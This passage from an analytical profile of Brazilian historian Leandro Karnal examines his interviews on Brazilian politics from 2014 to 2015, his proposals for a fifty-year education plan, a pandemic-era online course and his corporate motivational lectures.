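Karnal returned to the theme on CNN Tonight on 19 August 2020, in the episode on conspiracy theories. He blamed universities, teachers and scientists, including himself, for failing to explain science to the public, and said they needed at least to start stating the obvious. This was a strong argument for having academics on television while false stories about the virus were circulating. It also supports his own approach on the programme, which was to explain where an idea came from and which claims had evidence.

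That defence applies less well to the motivational lectures, which explained very little history or science. In an April 2017 interview in *Veja*, cited by Nicolazzi, Karnal defended these separately, saying that he mixes jokes with learned quotations to draw people towards authors worth reading. Finding out how many of the 25,000 people in Rio went on to read Sartre would require a follow-up survey.

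## What he tells audiences in interviews and lectures

In November 2014, a few weeks after President Dilma Rousseff won a second term, Karnal gave IHU a long interview about Brazilian politics. He was much gloomier than he would later be in front of the cosmetics sellers in Rio. He thought the two sides had just spent months hating each other over very little, and that no president was likely to transform the country.

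### The 2014 interview

The Workers' Party (PT) and the Brazilian Social Democracy Party (PSDB) had taken the top two places in every presidential election since 1994. The PT grew out of strikes in São Paulo's industrial suburbs near the end of the military dictatorship. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a union leader in those strikes, became president in 2003, and Rousseff succeeded him. The PSDB broke away from the larger PMDB, whose members were notorious for trading support for jobs and favours. The sociologist Fernando Henrique Cardoso, of the PSDB, was president before Lula. The party's 2014 candidate, Aécio Neves, lost to Rousseff by about three percentage points.

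Karnal said Brazil had never had an election between two such similar projects. Both candidates defended capitalism, one with rather more state involvement. Both promised to keep Bolsa Família, the cash benefit for poor families, and both their parties faced allegations of corruption. He said banks had never done so well as under Lula, and that no government of either party had broken up the large estates. Karnal did see a difference in foreign policy, but he said nobody at a rally has an opinion about Mercosur, the South American trade bloc.

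Karnal thought both parties had become more conservative in order to govern. Before taking office, Lula published a letter promising to honour Brazil's contracts. Karnal compared Lula with Marshal Deodoro da Fonseca, who overthrew the emperor in 1889 and then assured the country's creditors that they would get their money.

Karnal is persuasive on banks and land. Bolsa Família is weaker evidence, because two candidates can agree on a policy after one party has won the argument about it. He conceded in the same interview that the programme had improved income distribution, which is a fairly big achievement for a government.

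He then argued that the likeness had sharpened the hatred. Grêmio and Internacional, the rival football clubs of Porto Alegre, differ only in their colours, he said, but a supporter needs an opponent in order to know who he is. Likewise, he argued, candidates who could not set themselves apart by their programmes had to do it by hatred. His argument resembles Freud's idea of the narcissism of small differences, and he described this hatred as more psychoanalytic than political.

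But Karnal also said hatred would have been understandable between real opposites, such as the Communists and Nazis who competed for German votes in 1932. If both likeness and difference produce hatred, the hatred of 2014 is not evidence that the parties were alike. He also gave a more ordinary cause, that some traditional passengers disliked sharing the airport with poorer Brazilians who had started to fly. That suggests at least some class conflict, yet he called the idea of a campaign of rich against poor a smokescreen.

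To rebut the claim that Rousseff owed her victory to poor north-easterners on benefits, Karnal wrongly said that half her votes came from the rich Southeast. The share was a little over a third, according to the official count, about the same as in the Northeast. His broader point still holds, since she could not have won without her votes in the Southeast.

When IHU asked whether the scandal at Petrobras, the state oil company, already justified impeaching Rousseff, Karnal said it did not. He said an inquiry showing that she had taken part in the fraud would change his answer, and added that the marches demanding her removal had been very small. He thought Brazilians had too little experience of democracy to lose an election without looking for a reason to depose the winner.

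The Senate removed Rousseff in August 2016 for breaking budget rules in 2015, not for fraud at Petrobras. So Karnal's answer was right for November 2014, and the condition he set was never met. But he was wrong about the marches, and he repeated the mistake in his next interview with the institute, IHU On-Line (2015), guessing that protests in Brazil last three weeks at most. He admitted this was intuition, not science. In March 2016, a year after the first big marches, Rousseff's opponents held their largest.

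Karnal was more accurate about Congress, warning in the 2015 interview that a weak president who depended on the PMDB would have to give in to every demand. The PMDB abandoned Rousseff the following year, and its leader, Vice-President Michel Temer, took her place.

### June 2013 and the new right

Karnal also played down the protests of June 2013, which began over a 20-centavo rise in São Paulo's bus fares and spread across the country. He thought they really were about the fare, because the movement shrank once the authorities cancelled the increase, though many marchers insisted that they wanted much more than cheaper buses. Even if 100,000 people had filled the streets of São Paulo, he said, another 11.9 million had stayed at home, and many of them probably disapproved. In 2014 voters chose two candidates from established parties for the final round and eliminated Marina Silva, the candidate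 closest to being a newcomer.

Karnal said that the June 2013 protests left nothing behind, but he also mentioned that some people believed they had produced a new right similar to the Tea Party in the United States. According to this theory, the new right was hostile to parties and wanted to bring governments down but had no plan to run one. If the theory was right, Karnal said, June had incubated "the egg of the fascist serpent". He called this a hypothesis that still needed checking.

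In October 2018 Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who had spent decades in Congress, won the presidency with 55 per cent of the vote. The PSDB's candidate, Geraldo Alckmin, had received less than 5 per cent in the first round. The new right turned out to want state power very much. The election result fits the hypothesis much better than it fits the claim that June 2013 left no legacy. It doesn't prove that the protests caused Bolsonaro's victory, because a deep recession, a huge corruption investigation and the impeachment all came in between.

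Karnal's description of a diffuse reactionary mood among both poor and rich has aged better than either of these remarks. He cited support for the death penalty, for trying younger teenagers as adults and for attacks on minorities. He added that voters had just elected an even more conservative Congress, and that the contest between Rousseff and Neves had little to do with it. Many of Bolsonaro's later voters held these views, which an observer who watched only the PT and the PSDB could easily have missed.

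The 2018 result is awkward for his claim about the two parties, because if they were interchangeable, it is odd that the PT reached the final round while the PSDB collapsed. But Alckmin left the PSDB and became Lula's running mate in 2022, which would have been hard to imagine if the two sides had wanted different societies.

### Waiting for a saviour

These judgements rest on an argument about colonial history. Sebastian, the young king of Portugal, disappeared in a battle in Morocco in August 1578, and for generations people expected him to come back. Karnal said that Brazilians were still waiting for him. In his view, they hope that one ruler will put everything in order, and they place this hope in presidents, never in legislators. Occasionally they place it in a judge, as they had with Joaquim Barbosa, who handled a famous corruption case at the Supreme Court.

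The next such judge was Sergio Moro, who presided over much of the corruption investigation known as Lava Jato ("Car Wash"). In May 2017, three days after questioning Lula, he spoke at the London School of Economics, where some of the audience booed him and others gave him an ovation, according to Congresso em Foco's *Moro e Cardozo debatem sobre Brasil na Inglaterra sob vaias e aplausos*. He became Bolsonaro's justice minister and resigned in April 2020, when Bolsonaro decided to replace the head of the federal police. Some of the enthusiasm for Moro seems to have lasted. DFRLab's *Top tweets about Brazilian justice minister’s resignation suggest Bolsonaro losing support on…* (2020) examined the 50 most retweeted posts about the resignation and found only three that supported the president, two of them written by Bolsonaro himself. Retweets are a poor measure of public opinion, but the episode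 fits Karnal's account of how Brazilians place their hopes in one man.

Karnal expected little from politics. He borrowed the Portuguese conservative João Pereira Coutinho's line that a government's job is not to create paradise but at most to avoid hell. Even in rich, orderly Norway, a young man took a rifle to an island and killed dozens of people. Karnal said that people who use street lighting want the light to come on, and that it hardly matters to them whether the mayor follows the Italian Marxist Gramsci or Milton Friedman.

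Karnal was also critical of his own profession. He said intellectuals like to think of themselves as midwives of new ideas but are usually closer to gravediggers. He described the effect of academic history on society as "zero", though he thought a school textbook might do a little more. Paulo Coelho's novels, he said, had probably shaped Brazilians' ideas about politics more than any historian had. He believed that if anything could change the country, it was the classroom rather than the presidential palace, and acknowledged that people would expect a teacher to say so.

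### Planning schools for fifty years

Karnal said more about that classroom in May 2015, when he went to Unisinos to speak to about a thousand trainee teachers on why they should stay in the profession. In an interview beforehand, he used his complaint about doctoral students who misplaced a grave accent as an example in a larger argument about feedback. A surgeon who makes a mistake loses the patient and an engineer's bridge falls down, he said, but a teacher's mistake may not show for 20 years, and by then nobody can trace it. Teachers can therefore come to feel, he argued, that what they do makes no difference.

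This is a good argument, though the delay need not be so long. Brazil had been testing fifth- and ninth-year pupils nationally for a decade by then, so weak teaching could show up well before anyone started a doctorate. However, the results of such tests are about schools and rarely identify individual teachers.

Karnal told IHU On-Line that education works over generations, while politicians think in four-year terms. He wanted Brazil to adopt a 50-year plan that no minister could alter, starting with the adults who could not read at all, about 10 per cent by his estimate. University students on scholarships would give up weekends and holidays to teach them. Functional illiteracy, which leaves people unable to follow a simple manual, would take longer to address. With a full effort, he said, Brazil could guarantee everyone a minimum education by 2050.

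Karnal's models were South Korea, which he said was level with Brazil in 1960, and Cuba, which taught most of its illiterate adults to read within about three years. He added that the Cuban government had forced young people into the cane fields to do the teaching. The comparison doesn't show whether a democracy with many more people could move as fast without compulsion.

He was also too bleak about the record. He said that total illiteracy had resisted one programme after another, but census figures show that the share of adults who were illiterate fell from about a quarter in 1980 to just under a tenth in 2010. Brazil did have a long-term plan, too. In 2014 Congress had passed a ten-year plan that promised to end illiteracy by 2024, though about 5 per cent of adults still could not read that year. Karnal might reasonably reply that he meant this kind of plan when he complained of guidelines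 that exist only for show.

A plan would also need better teachers. Clever students choose medicine or law, he said, because teaching brings less money and prestige, and many parents regard a teacher as a superior babysitter. He thought good teachers mattered more than equipment, because a good teacher can manage under a tree and a bad one can waste a modern laboratory. He had expressed the same preference in *Conversas com um jovem professor*.

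Karnal was relaxed about technology. He described an American school where children learned to write on tablets. A visitor asked how they would write without one, and the teacher replied that they would do what the visitor did without a pen. Karnal insisted that his students in 2015 were as intelligent as those of 1985, though they could follow more things at once and concentrated less on each. His ideal pupil could send a good WhatsApp message and read a passage of *Os Lusíadas*, the sixteenth-century Portuguese epic, but Karnal was not sure this was possible.

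If formal writing is in decline everywhere and people may soon do without it, as Karnal suggested, a misplaced grave accent is a poor measure of a failed education. He came close to resolving this tension when he said that the pupil was his starting point and not his destination. On that view, schools should begin with the habits children bring from their phones, then teach what they won't learn from their phones, such as how to tell good information from bad.

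### A course for working adults

During the pandemic, Karnal taught one of the two classes in a short online course at PUCRS. His subject was how to resume professional and personal life after the pandemic. Luiza Helena Trajano, who chairs the board of the retailer Magazine Luiza, taught the other class. The university aimed the course at people coping with home working, distancing and an economic crisis.

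His slides are mostly headings, but their order gives a fair idea of the class. He began with the pandemic and "three crises", then named three irrational reactions: nostalgia, denial and hysteria. He then turned to the challenge of change, with one slide just on fear, and to "what the storm teaches". The later slides covered time, life projects, "productive restlessness", resilience, the future of work, emotional intelligence and autonomy. For further reading he suggested Yuval Noah Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, George Orwell's *1984* and Randall Munroe's *What If?*, which gives scientific answers to absurd questions.

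According to the course summary, which is blunter, only action changes a reality, and the one productive attitude is "optimistic and strategic" action. It adds that people who invest more in their education will adapt better to a changing market. These lines closely match Karnal's slides, although the summary also covers Trajano's class.

In 2014 Karnal professed a "structural pessimism" about human beings and said that most people, out of inertia, prefer things as they have always been. That message would hardly have suited the people taking his course, who had signed up in order to change. He recommends education in both the interviews and the course, but in the interviews he describes it as a way to form citizens that takes half a century of public effort, while in the course he presents it as something an employee acquires to stay employable.

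The slides also cover inequality and the role of the state, between the space for home and work and the management of time. Karnal may have talked about them at length, but a practical course will tend to spend longer on time management, because employees can act on that advice quickly and can do very little about the state.

### The lecture circuit

Karnal's clients include Hinode, the cosmetics company that hired him for the Rio lecture. A former seamstress and a former metalworker started it in 1988 in Barueri, outside São Paulo. By 2017 it had more than 400 franchises and rewarded its sellers by rank. According to Nicolazzi, one rank earned a cruise along the Brazilian coast, another earned a trip to Tahiti and a Rolex, and those at the top received a luxury car. At the lecture, the most successful sellers watched Karnal from white sofas while waiters served them.

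Karnal has also spoken at universities, and the website that sold his talks offered companies a wide range of subjects, including change management, corruption, the successful life and entrepreneurship. It offered the last of these although he had called entrepreneurship, in Uberlândia, the most imbecilic magic formula that capitalism had ever created.

In Rio, Karnal spoke to sellers for exactly one hour, using himself as the example. He told them that he got up at four every morning, that he had avoided too many parties as a student, and that he had wanted to be Alexander the Great, not Alexander the Medium. He called himself the majority shareholder in his own existence. He explained that the word "enthusiast" originally meant someone full of god, which the largely Christian audience liked. At the end he told them it was the first day of the rest of their lives and took a selfie.

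He also told them that a crisis like the recession opens up new prospects and separates the professional from the amateur. The pandemic slide about learning from the storm seems to extend this idea. The idea may help someone who still has customers and needs the courage to call them, but it explains recessions poorly, because people who work hard also lose their jobs when spending falls. Karnal had taken the economy more seriously in 2014, when he told IHU that slower growth would wear down the next government whichever candidate had won.
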